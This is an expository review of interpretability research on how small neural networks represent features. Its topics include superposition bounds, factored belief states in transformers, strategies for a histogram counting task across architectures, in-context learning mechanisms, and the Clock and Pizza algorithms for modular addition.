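In a counting task with 32 tokens and a width of 16, the token embeddings can't all be orthogonal. Among any 32 unit vectors in 16 dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute cosine similarity of √(16/(16 × 31)) or more, which is about 0.18 and corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. For a pair at this minimum, a feature with a value of 1 on one vector changes the readout of the other by about 0.18.

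The bound follows from a 32 × 32 table of all the dot products. Each vector's product with itself is 1, so the table's eigenvalues sum to 32. At most 16 of them are nonzero because the vectors lie in 16 dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least 64, which it reaches when all 16 equal 2. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the table's squared entries. The 32 diagonal entries contribute 32, leaving at least 32 for the other 992. The average squared overlap is then at least 32/992, or 1/31, so the largest overlap is at least the square root of 1/31.

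However many vectors are added, the bound never exceeds 0.25 in 16 dimensions or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Actual overlaps can be larger, because a set of vectors reaches the bound only if every pair overlaps equally. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that this is impossible for more than *m*(*m* + 1)/2 vectors in *m* dimensions, or 136 vectors in 16 dimensions.

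The number of features active at once matters more. In the best arrangement of 32 vectors, two active features with a value of 1 and random signs typically cause interference of about 0.25 in the readout of a third. If all 31 other features are active, the interference is about as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) for a single linear readout that has to work for every combination of *k* active features. The width this readout needs grows almost in proportion to *k*², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

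Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024; also described by Shi and colleagues) consider a network that must determine, for each of *n* given pairs of features, whether both features are active. Storing the *n* answers takes a width proportional to log *n*, but computing them takes a width of at least about √*n* if the design must handle any list of *n* pairs with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight.

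Training doesn't always find a way to compute in superposition, even when one exists. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, and it outperformed a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the others. According to Shi and colleagues, later experiments showed that this advantage came from an unintended mixture of features in the target outputs. Without this mixture, the network trained with squared error handled half of the features and ignored the rest. It used its neurons to handle all 100 only when the training objective penalized large errors more heavily, for example by using the fourth power of the error.

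Overlap can also make a network easier to fool. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for a small change that activates many overlapping directions at once. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), who trained small classifiers on synthetic data. When the width equaled the number of classes, the learned directions were at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. This is good evidence that overlap caused the weakness in these classifiers, but it is less clear how much overlap contributes in ordinary deep networks.

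### Feature frequency and scaling laws

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of toy model, with up to 10,240 features, to study what happens when some features are much more common than others. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented only the most common features. The loss depended on the total frequency of the features left out, so how fast it fell with width depended on the data.

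They also tried the reverse of weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector toward length 1. The networks then represented all the features, and the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the width *m* for a wide range of frequency distributions. This fits the Welch bound, which puts the smallest possible squared overlap at about 1/*m* when there are many features. The most common features had longer vectors and smaller overlaps than the rest. If frequencies fell steeply enough from common to rare features, the loss fell faster than 1/*m*.

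Liu and colleagues propose that superposition helps explain neural scaling laws, the regular decrease in loss as models grow. They fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to the width *m* raised to the power −0.91 (±0.04). This is close to the −1 that the toy model predicts: doubling the width removes about 47 percent of this part of the loss, compared with a predicted 50 percent. The average squared overlap between the models' unembedding vectors was also roughly 1/*m*.

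The overlap measurement is weak evidence for this explanation, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The fitted exponent is more informative, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they haven't measured it. They also treat each token as one feature and, as Shi and colleagues point out, don't measure the layers in between. A stronger test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and depth.

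Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over training time in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. When they forced superposition in a simplified model, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, regardless of the data's statistics.

### Features that occur together

Words and concepts in real text are correlated, unlike the features in these toy models, which mostly occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the 2022 model on Wikipedia passages, representing each passage by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Interference between these correlated features often improved the result.

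For example, "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so "December" raised the restored value for "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions almost canceled out. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself, and the network could hardly restore it when it was the only word in the list. The surrounding words improved the result in 81 percent of the real passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal.

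A simpler experiment shows how width affects the arrangement. The data had 12 features in a circle, each most strongly correlated with its neighbors. In fewer than six dimensions, the learned directions formed a ring. In six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, as in the table above, and in 12 dimensions they were all at right angles. The months formed a similar ring in the Wikipedia model, which disappeared once the network was wide enough. An ordered pattern among Roman numerals persisted at greater widths, so one network can arrange different groups of features differently.

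Weight decay also encouraged features to share directions. Giving each of *d* features a direction of length 1 requires a total squared length of *d*, while projecting the data onto its *m* main directions of variation requires only *m*. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the second approach needs one fiftieth as much. Prieto and colleagues saw related words form clusters at this width. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, weight decay made networks drop features, probably because sharing directions doesn't reduce the total squared length when features occur independently.

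Some geometric patterns form because the task requires them, not because width is limited. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to determine the relative positions of two US cities, such as whether one is northwest of the other. No pair appeared more than once, so the cities weren't correlated in the data, yet their embeddings contained a map. Keeping only the map's coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent.

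### Joint and factored beliefs

Some data have a structure that lets a network use fewer dimensions without losing information. Suppose there are two hidden processes, each with states A and B. An observer could store a probability for each of the four combinations, which vary in three dimensions because they sum to one. But if the processes are independent, the observer needs to store only two numbers, the probability that the first is in A and the probability that the second is. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, multiplication gives 0.24 for AA, 0.56 for AB, 0.06 for BA and 0.14 for BB.

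Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call these the joint and factored representations. If part *n* of a process has a belief state with $d_n$ entries, the dimensions required are

$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

The factored representation gives each part its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. It needs a number of dimensions that grows linearly with the number of parts, whereas the joint representation needs exponentially many.

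Factoring loses no information if the parts are conditionally independent given the tokens seen so far. The parts can still influence each other, as long as the tokens reveal that influence. If some correlation remains, the factored version can't represent it. For example, if two parts can each be in state A or B, the beliefs "both in A or both in B, with equal probability" and "all four combinations equally likely" both give each part a 0.5 probability of being in A, so the factored version can't distinguish them.

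Shai and colleagues combined five processes to find out which representation transformers learn. Three were Mess3 processes and two were versions of Bloch Walk. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate Bloch Walk, but a predictor can still summarize its past in two numbers. Each process emitted a symbol at every step, and each combination of five symbols had its own token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens with no indication that they had parts. The joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

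### Ten dimensions instead of 242

Shai and colleagues found that a four-layer transformer with a width of 120 learned the factored representation when the five processes were independent. The number of principal components that accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the final residual stream fell from about 100 before training to 11, compared with 10 for an exact factored representation and 135 for an exact joint one.

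In a second version of the data, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behavior depended on the symbols from those before it. Their states were now correlated, but the tokens still contained enough information to track each process separately. The network again used about ten dimensions.

A width of 120 is too small for all 242 dimensions, so these results alone don't show what a network would do with more room. But a version with a width of 480 also learned the factored representation. Training used no weight decay, so that can't explain the compression either.

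The subspaces for different processes were also nearly at right angles. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions used for each added up to 14, while all the processes together used 12. If the subspaces had overlapped heavily, the sum would have been much larger than 12. The token embeddings already had this separation, with about 12 important directions, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four.

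The transformer's output layer may be one reason for factoring. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum. Logits are log probabilities up to a constant, so each process can add its own contribution to them. The exact logits therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, and computing them does not require the full joint representation at the final layer. This makes that layer's low dimensionality less surprising, although the network still had to learn the decomposition.

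### Factoring when it costs accuracy

In the third version of the data, a random token replaced the real one with probability ε. This makes the factored representation inexact, because the observer doesn't know whether a given token is real and provides information about all five processes, or is random and provides none.

A simplified case with two processes shows the problem. Suppose all four combinations of states are equally likely, and 20 percent of tokens are random while the rest reveal both states. After a token that indicates A for both processes, the exact probability is 0.85 that both are in A and 0.05 for each of the other three combinations. Each process considered separately has a 0.9 probability of being in A. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives only a 0.01 probability that both are in B, one fifth of the correct value.

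Shai and colleagues tried seven noise levels from 0.1 to 50 percent. In every case, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With 5 percent noise or less, they stayed close to the noise-free result. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the model's predictions improved, but even at 50 percent the number of dimensions remained closer to that expected for a factored representation than for a joint one.

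The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, a tendency to learn factored representations even when another solution would predict better. But the early stage may have a simpler explanation. Most of the useful information is about each process on its own, and the model may learn this first because doing so reduces the loss most. Learning the correlations between processes reduces the loss less, so it would happen later even without a bias toward factoring.

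Recurrent networks also learned factored representations, though less cleanly. One with a width of 64 used about 16 dimensions. Another had a width of 256, which was enough for the joint representation, but its representation still ended up closer to the factored one. Factoring is therefore unlikely to be caused by attention or anything else that only transformers have.

Compression in a trained network doesn't show that limited width forced it. A better test is to train a wider network on the same data and see whether the compression remains. Extra width removed the overlap completely in Prieto and colleagues' experiment with 12 features, but in the five-process experiment, a network four times as wide still used the compact representation.

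Overlapping directions don't necessarily indicate a shortage of dimensions either. The three corners of a Mess3 belief triangle, measured from its center, are 120 degrees apart, like three features in superposition in two dimensions. But three probabilities that sum to one have only two free dimensions, so a third dimension would add nothing. Sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into many separate directions, rest on the assumption that all concepts would be at right angles if the network had enough dimensions. Shai and colleagues see the triangle as evidence against this assumption.

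### Agents that interact

The processes in the chain influenced each other in only one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond to one another. Each agent is a small random machine with a hidden state, and its actions become another agent's input. If an observer sees all the actions and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, those beliefs stay independent, so a factored representation loses no information.

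In one experiment, the agents formed a ring and each passed its output to the next. Each agent had nine possible combinations of state and pending action, so beliefs about *N* agents need 8*N* dimensions in factored form and 9*ᴺ* − 1 in joint form. For five agents, that is 40 compared with 59,048. The exact beliefs don't vary equally in all of these dimensions, so Ehrlich and colleagues again counted the components that explained 95 percent of the variance. With three, four and five agents, the count for the transformers was within one of the count for the exact factored beliefs. Joint beliefs would have taken 19, 52 and 124 components.

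This method can't count features in superposition, because they share dimensions. The researchers therefore also tested whether a network used the beliefs it represented. In a network trained on two interacting agents, they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. The predictions changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, closing about 98 percent of the gap between no effect and the ideal result. This is stronger evidence than the dimension counts, although the intervention didn't work well for every process they tried.

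Hiding one agent's actions made the representation larger. An unseen action leaves the agents' states correlated, much as noise does in the five-process experiment, so the observer can no longer track each agent separately. In one set of processes, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks used 16 and 27 on average, and they used more with hidden actions in all ten comparisons. Removing information from the data can therefore make a network's representation more complex without any change to the architecture.

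## One counting task under several architectures

The constraints covered so far usually act together, and the histogram task is simple enough to show how. In this task, a network must report how often each token occurs in its input. For the input A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced the task along with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

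Behrens and colleagues compared six small architectures on this task in a 2025 paper that grew out of *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024). In their main setting, the alphabet has 32 tokens and every input is ten tokens long. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and no position vectors, causal mask or layer normalization. The value vectors are the embeddings themselves, so the head adds a weighted sum of embeddings to the embedding at each position. The feed-forward layer then produces a score for each possible count.

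The architectures differ in how the head sets its weights. With fixed mixing, the weights depend only on position. With content-based mixing, they come from comparing queries with keys, as in ordinary attention. Either kind can pass its weights through softmax or use them directly. Another variant uses content-based mixing with a start token in front of the input.

### Comparing tokens or storing the alphabet

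In relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with all the others, and the feed-forward layer only has to read off the result. Suppose the dot product of two embeddings is 2 if they belong to the same token and 1 if they don't. Suppose also that every embedding has the same component, one unit, along a shared direction. A head without softmax can use the dot products directly as weights. If the current token occurs *c* times in an input of ten, the total along the shared direction is

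$$1 + 2c + (10 - c) = 11 + c$$

where the 1 comes from the embedding already at that position. The total is the same for any token that occurs *c* times, so one hidden neuron is enough to pass it on. If *z* is the total minus 11, the output layer can give each possible count *k* a score of *kz* − *k*²/2, which is highest when *k* equals *z*.

In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer stores the whole alphabet, with one hidden neuron for each token, and attention can be a fixed average. For example, in the sequence A B D D B B, with orthogonal embeddings of length 1, the head at the first B gives that position a weight of 2/7 and the other five positions 1/7 each. Adding this average to the embedding already in the residual stream gives a vector containing 1 + 4/7 of B, 2/7 of D and 1/7 of A. Each neuron measures how much of its own token is present and subtracts 8/7. The B neuron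 is left with 3/7, which represents a count of 3, and ReLU sets the other neurons' negative values to zero. The current token's embedding in the residual stream therefore determines which token's count the layer outputs.

At a width of 32, a feed-forward layer has 1,386 parameters with 32 neurons and 53 with one. However, content-based mixing needs 2,048 parameters for its query and key matrices, while fixed mixing needs only 100. So relation-based counting doesn't necessarily make the whole network smaller, but Behrens and colleagues found that, among the trained networks, the architectures capable of relation-based counting reached high accuracy with fewer total parameters.

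### Why softmax needs a start token

With softmax, a direction that all tokens share no longer carries the count. Each token still contributes one unit times its attention weight, but the weights now sum to one. Attention therefore adds 1 along that direction and the position's own embedding adds another 1, for a total of 2 whatever the input contains.

A single neuron can't avoid this by projecting onto a direction along which the tokens differ. An input of ten identical tokens produces twice that token's embedding, and the network must answer "ten" for every such input. Because attention only averages, the neuron's value for any other input lies between the lowest and highest values from these uniform inputs. The output layer gives the answer "ten" over one unbroken range of values, so the network would answer "ten" for every input.

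The count is still present along each token's own direction. If the embeddings are orthogonal and attention scores are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, one matching token gets 23 percent of the attention, two together get 40 percent, and three get 54 percent. To use these shares, the feed-forward layer must identify the token being counted, so the network resorts to an inventory.

A start token makes relation-based counting possible again because it is included in the average but not in the count. If its score ties with those of the matching tokens and the head suppresses the rest, its weight is 1/2 for a count of 1, 1/3 for a count of 2 and 1/4 for a count of 3. Its weight therefore encodes the count, which makes it more than an attention sink. One neuron can recover the count from the amount of the start token in the head's output. In Behrens and colleagues' construction, the start token's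 embedding is the sum of all the others, so it matches every token equally well.

*Thinking Like Transformers* describes the start token as a "neutral" position for the same reason. Its RASP program for the task needs one head with a start token and two without. In the two-head version, one head treats an ordinary position as neutral and the other corrects for it. These head counts are upper bounds, and inventory-based counting needs only one head and no start token if the feed-forward layer is large enough.

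It can do so partly because every input has the same length. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a softmax layer without position vectors gives the same output when an input is written twice in a row, even though every count doubles. The layer's average gives each token's proportion, which determines its count only if the length is known. A start token also solves this problem, because the longer input still has only one.

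### The phase diagram

Behrens and colleagues trained networks with 14 widths and 14 numbers of hidden neurons, both ranging from 1 to 128. They trained each combination five times for each architecture, each time on 5 million random inputs. They mapped the accuracies in a phase diagram, which has regions where an architecture succeeds and regions where it fails. The borders between these regions lay close to the limits they had calculated.

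| Mixing | Softmax | Start token | Strategy | Hidden neurons | Calculated minimum width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | No | Inventory | 32 | 29 |
| Fixed | Yes | No | Inventory | 32 | 29 |
| Content-based | No | No | Relation | 1 | 30 |
| Content-based | No | Yes | Relation | 1 | 30 |
| Content-based | Yes | No | Inventory | 32 | 8 |
| Content-based | Yes | Yes | Relation | 1 | 8 |

At a width of 32 or more, all the embeddings can be at right angles, and every architecture in the table has a hand-built solution that makes no errors. Adding softmax to content-based mixing raises the number of neurons from 1 to 32, and adding a start token brings it back to 1. Nothing else changes between these rows, so the comparison is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes the switch in strategy. For networks with softmax and no start token, the argument about uniform inputs shows that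 1 neuron is too few, while the evidence that 2 to 31 are too few comes from training.

### Below a width of 32

In narrower networks the embeddings have to overlap, as the Welch bound requires, and each count picks up interference from the other tokens. But counts are whole numbers, so the network can tolerate some error. Suppose it uses fixed mixing and no two embeddings overlap by more than *M*. A token that occurs once, alongside nine others, could produce a reading as high as 1 + 9*M*. A token that occurs twice could produce one as low as 2 − 8*M*. The first is sure to stay below the second only if 17*M* is less than 1. If the embeddings reach the Welch bound, the width must be at least 29.

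Relation-based counting without softmax needs one more dimension for the shared direction. If such a network also has 32 hidden neurons, a token that doesn't match gets an attention weight of at most *M*, and the current token's neuron picks up at most a fraction *M* of it. The token's interference is therefore at most *M*², which lowers the calculated width to 12. All these figures are best cases, because at some widths no set of embeddings reaches the Welch bound.

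Softmax tolerates far more overlap because exponentials magnify the differences between scores. For example, five coordinates of +1 or −1 are enough to give each of 32 tokens a different binary code. The dot product of a code with itself is 5, and with any other code it is at most 3. If the head multiplies these products by 3, a matching token gets at least *e*⁶ (about 400) times the weight of any other.

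For networks with softmax and content-based mixing, Behrens and colleagues calculate a sufficient width of

$$\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil + 2$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the alphabet and the brackets mean rounding up. For 32 tokens, log₂ 33 is about 5.04, which rounds up to 6, so the width is 8. The text of the paper gives 7 instead. It also gives 6 for 31 tokens, where the formula gives 7, so the text is one below the formula both times. The main experiments can't settle which is right, because they included widths of 6 and 8 but not 7.

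The same formula applies with and without a start token, but completely suppressing the other tokens works only when there is a start token. Without one, complete suppression would give the matching tokens all the attention however many there were, and the count would be lost. The head must therefore leave the other tokens some weight, which also lets in some of their interference.

Behrens and colleagues also describe a hand-built solution with a width of 4 (the 2024 version gives 2), but training never produced it. The architecture can express such a solution, so the failure at this width comes from training. Solutions this narrow need increasingly precise arithmetic as the alphabet and the input grow, just as a head of size 2 does when it must distinguish many tokens spaced around a circle.

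Longer inputs also require more precision. With a start token, the weights for counts of 1 and 2 differ by 0.17, while those for counts of 9 and 10 differ by 0.009. Yehudai and colleagues analyze a similar solution, in which the current position attends only to matching tokens and the feed-forward layer has to turn 1/*c* back into *c*. They prove that this takes a number of hidden neurons proportional to the input length. Their network needs more than the single neuron in the table because it must output the count as one number. Behrens and colleagues' networks have a separate output for every possible count, so the output layer grows with the input length instead.

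Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on inputs of 50 to 200 tokens. Errors increased as the vocabulary grew beyond the width, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. The researchers describe a sharp threshold where vocabulary size equals width, but also report that performance declined steadily. These networks had to give the frequency of every token in the vocabulary, which is harder than counting the token at each position. The results therefore don't contradict the success of narrow softmax networks on ten-token inputs.

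### What training finds

The trained networks broadly follow the two strategies but don't copy the hand-built weights. Behrens and colleagues examined a 99.9 percent accurate network with softmax, a start token, a width of 45 and only two hidden neurons. Its head gave *less* attention to matching tokens than to the others, whereas the hand-built head gives them more. The start token's weight still depended on the count, but with this pattern it should rise with the count instead of falling.

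To check what the feed-forward layer was using, the researchers gave it artificial mixtures of embeddings and varied the amount of the start token. The predicted count changed at the right points, regardless of which ordinary tokens were in the mixture. In networks with an inventory, the prediction depended mainly on the amount of the current token and hardly on the other tokens. These tests are better evidence for the strategies than accuracy alone, because they change the quantity each strategy should depend on.

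When a network has room for both strategies, it is harder to tell which one it has learned. A network with content-based mixing and no softmax can count with one neuron, but with 32 or more it could also store the alphabet. The best accuracy for this architecture fell from 100 to 99 percent when the number of neurons reached 32. Behrens and colleagues looked at the singular values of the feed-forward layer's first matrix, which show how many directions it responds to strongly. In networks that can only use an inventory, the values dropped visibly after the 32nd, as expected for an alphabet of 32. The drop was less clear in networks that could use either strategy, but a few networks with softmax and a start token had the inventory pattern. Some networks may combine the two strategies, and the researchers left open whether training tends to produce the larger solution when there is room for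 it.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, partly answer this question for ordinary softmax attention. They used the same alphabet and input length, but their networks had a width of 128, four heads and position vectors. They compared four feed-forward layers with about the same number of parameters: a plain layer; a gated layer, which multiplies two transformed versions of its input; a mixture of experts, which sends each token to one of four smaller networks; and a layer that combines gating with experts. All four had more than enough neurons to store the alphabet.

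After training, they measured how accurately a linear probe could read the count after attention, and how many hidden neurons responded mainly to particular tokens.

| Feed-forward layer | Probe accuracy after attention | Token-selective neurons | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76% | 33% | Relation-style |
| Mixture of experts | 90% | 50% | Relation-style |
| Gated | 28% | 93% | Inventory-style |
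| Gated mixture of experts | 37% | 96% | Inventory-style |

A probe on the embeddings alone was about 18 percent accurate, so attention in the gated networks added little information about the count that a probe could read. Extra capacity in the feed-forward layer is therefore not enough to produce an inventory, and the kind of feed-forward layer affects what attention learns. Attention and the feed-forward layer can each adapt to the other. When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at its random starting weights, average accuracy was at least 98 percent for all four designs, and when they froze the feed-forward layer instead, it was at least 94 percent.

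The plain networks counted in a relation-based style without a start token, which the single-head networks with softmax could not do. This is consistent with the RASP program that replaces the start token with a second head. Position vectors could also help by marking one position as neutral. The labels "relation-based" and "inventory-based" are only approximate. The mixture of experts had more token-selective neurons than the plain layer, which suggests inventory-based counting, but its count was also easier to read after attention, as would be expected from relation-based counting.

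## Can the mechanism be predicted from architecture and data?

For the counting task, researchers could calculate which strategies an architecture allows. When it allowed both, the calculation didn't show which one training would produce. To predict a network's mechanism before training it, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Training brings the network close to the best possible predictor for its data.
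2. The structure of that predictor follows from the data.
3. The architecture leaves only one cheap way to implement it.
4. Training finds that way.

The first two premises are enough to predict how a network behaves, but predicting its mechanism takes all four. The constrained belief update is a prediction of the mechanism. It matched the decay of attention in Mess3 but failed for RRXOR.

### How close training comes to the best predictor

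Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested the first two premises on artificial data. In one data set, each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. They drew new chains for every training sequence, so a network could learn only what the sequences had in common. The best predictor for this data, which they call informed Bayes, is given the rule for drawing chains and infers the chains from the sequence so far.

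Researchers calculated the loss of informed Bayes, a predictor that treats two symbols as following separate chains, under conditions absent from training, and then tested trained transformers under the same conditions. In one test, they scrambled the token labels so that the symbols no longer followed separate chains. Informed Bayes should then have a higher loss than a predictor with the true probabilities, however long the sequence gets. The calculated difference was 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. In another test, they replaced one or both chains partway through a sequence. Replacing both was predicted to add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one, and it added 0.350.

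A third test used data in which all tokens tended to be followed by some of the same tokens. When a token appeared for the first time, informed Bayes could use what had followed the other tokens to predict what came next, and it did 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess. The transformer did 0.793 bits better.

Nothing in these predictions was fitted to the networks, so they are strong evidence that training came close to the best predictor. They are much weaker evidence about the mechanism, because any predictor that handles the two symbols separately and in the same way would show the doubling. Feder and Urbanke also acknowledge that a match in loss doesn't establish that a network calculates Bayesian probabilities internally.

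The first premise can also fail if the network is too small. In a harder version of the data, the table that assigns labels to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer which labels belonged together. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits more than a predictor with the true probabilities, which is worse than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training lost about 0.040, close to the informed Bayesian predictor's 0.038. A prediction based on the best predictor would therefore have been wrong about the two-layer networks.

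The second premise is easiest to satisfy when researchers generate the data themselves. It then also yields predictions about representations, such as the ten dimensions for five independent processes. But Feder and Urbanke point out that if the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no informed Bayes predictor for the network to approximate.

### Data diversity and four algorithms

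Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what happens when the same Markov chains come up repeatedly. They trained two-layer transformers of width 64 on sequences from a fixed set of chains, each with ten states. The networks had to use in-context learning, which means adapting to the current sequence without changing any weights. Earlier work had found four strategies for this task:

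| Strategy | What it measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Repeats those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which state follows which | Uses what followed the current state before |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Identifies the training chain and recalls its probabilities |
| 2-Mem | Which state follows which | Identifies the training chain and recalls its probabilities |

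Every network began with 1-Gen. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and they predicted poorly on new chains. Those trained on more than 94 switched abruptly to 2-Gen, which works on any chain. But memorizing gives a lower training loss, so those trained on up to roughly 7,000 chains eventually switched from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. Gibson and colleagues expect 2-Gen to be permanent above that number.

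The architecture and the task alone would not have been enough to predict which of these mechanisms a network would use, because that also depends on the number of chains and on when training stops. With 1,000 chains, for example, 2-Mem is the best predictor for the training data, but a network would be using 2-Gen if training stopped at certain points.

The strategies use different circuits. For 2-Gen, the network uses a version of the induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. For 2-Mem, the first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. The result is a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward layer combines it with the current state to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a different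 chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

Gibson and colleagues derived some of their results before measuring them and obtained others by measurement or fitting:

| Result | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the induction head to form, for sequences of length *N* | Derived | Proportional to *N*/log *N*, as measured |
| Growth of attention to the previous state after removing a short-range correlation from the data | Derived | Proportional to time squared instead of time, as measured |
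| Boundary between memorizing and generalizing | Measured | About 94 chains |
| Boundary above which networks never memorize | Fitted | About 7,000 chains |

The researchers derived the formation time by reducing the transformer to a handful of parameters and calculating the slope of the loss near the 1-Gen solution. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make the induction head take a little over three times as long to form. The rule held in the reduced model and in a transformer without its first feed-forward layer. It assumes plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding, and the researchers say the theory leaves out effects of more sophisticated optimizers and encodings. So even this derived result depends on the training method as well as on architecture and data.

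They explain the boundary at 94 chains as a race between the induction circuit and the memorization circuit. The circuit that starts to help first receives larger updates, while the other one's updates shrink. Two experiments support this. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. Slowing the learning didn't change what the network could compute, so this boundary isn't an architectural limit.

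The boundary at 7,000 chains probably is one, but the evidence is less direct. The time a network spent in 2-Gen grew so steeply with the number of chains that a curve fitted to it became infinite at about 7,000. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorized put the boundary at about 5,000. In a simplified network, the equivalent boundary rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a point. Removing a hidden layer from the part of the network that decodes the task vector lowered the boundary tenfold.

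The task-vector circuit can also generalize. In the simplified network, it matched 2-Gen on new chains if the training data were diverse enough and the vector could hold about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a chain's table of probabilities. The same predictor therefore has two quite different implementations, which contradicts the third premise, at least for networks wide enough to use either.

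### Two algorithms for modular addition

The best-known disagreement about whether a task has one solution concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Many networks placed the numbers around a circle and then used either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

On a 12-hour clock, neighboring hours are 30 degrees apart, so 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 120 degrees, the position of 4. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Attention can do this multiplication because a head multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens.

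The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies at 60 degrees, half the angle of the answer, 4. The sum 8 + 8 also gives 4 on a clock, but its midpoint is at 240 degrees, in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, like a cut across a pizza. The network only has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values that ReLU neurons compute easily.

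The weakness of this algorithm is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, although the sums differ. For a candidate answer *c*, the two algorithms produce the logits

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *w* is the angle between the positions of consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle was enough for only 33 percent accuracy, while three gave 91 percent.

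Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by mixing ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. Networks learned the Pizza algorithm when the share of ordinary attention was low and the Clock algorithm when it was high. The switch was sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to make it. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. They proposed this explanation after the experiments, and they drew the boundary between the two algorithms by fitting it to trained networks.

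Only 34 percent of the accurate one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Clock and Pizza therefore account for only a minority of the solutions they found.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes that the Clock occurs at all. The argument starts from the observation that a first-layer neuron's input is roughly one wave that depends on *a* plus another that depends on *b*:

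$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

If the two shifts, φ_L and φ_R, are equal in each neuron, the inputs to a group of such neurons depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle and form a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the Clock's circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both ordinary and constant attention. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock example formed a disc. Networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus, so the architecture affects the geometry.

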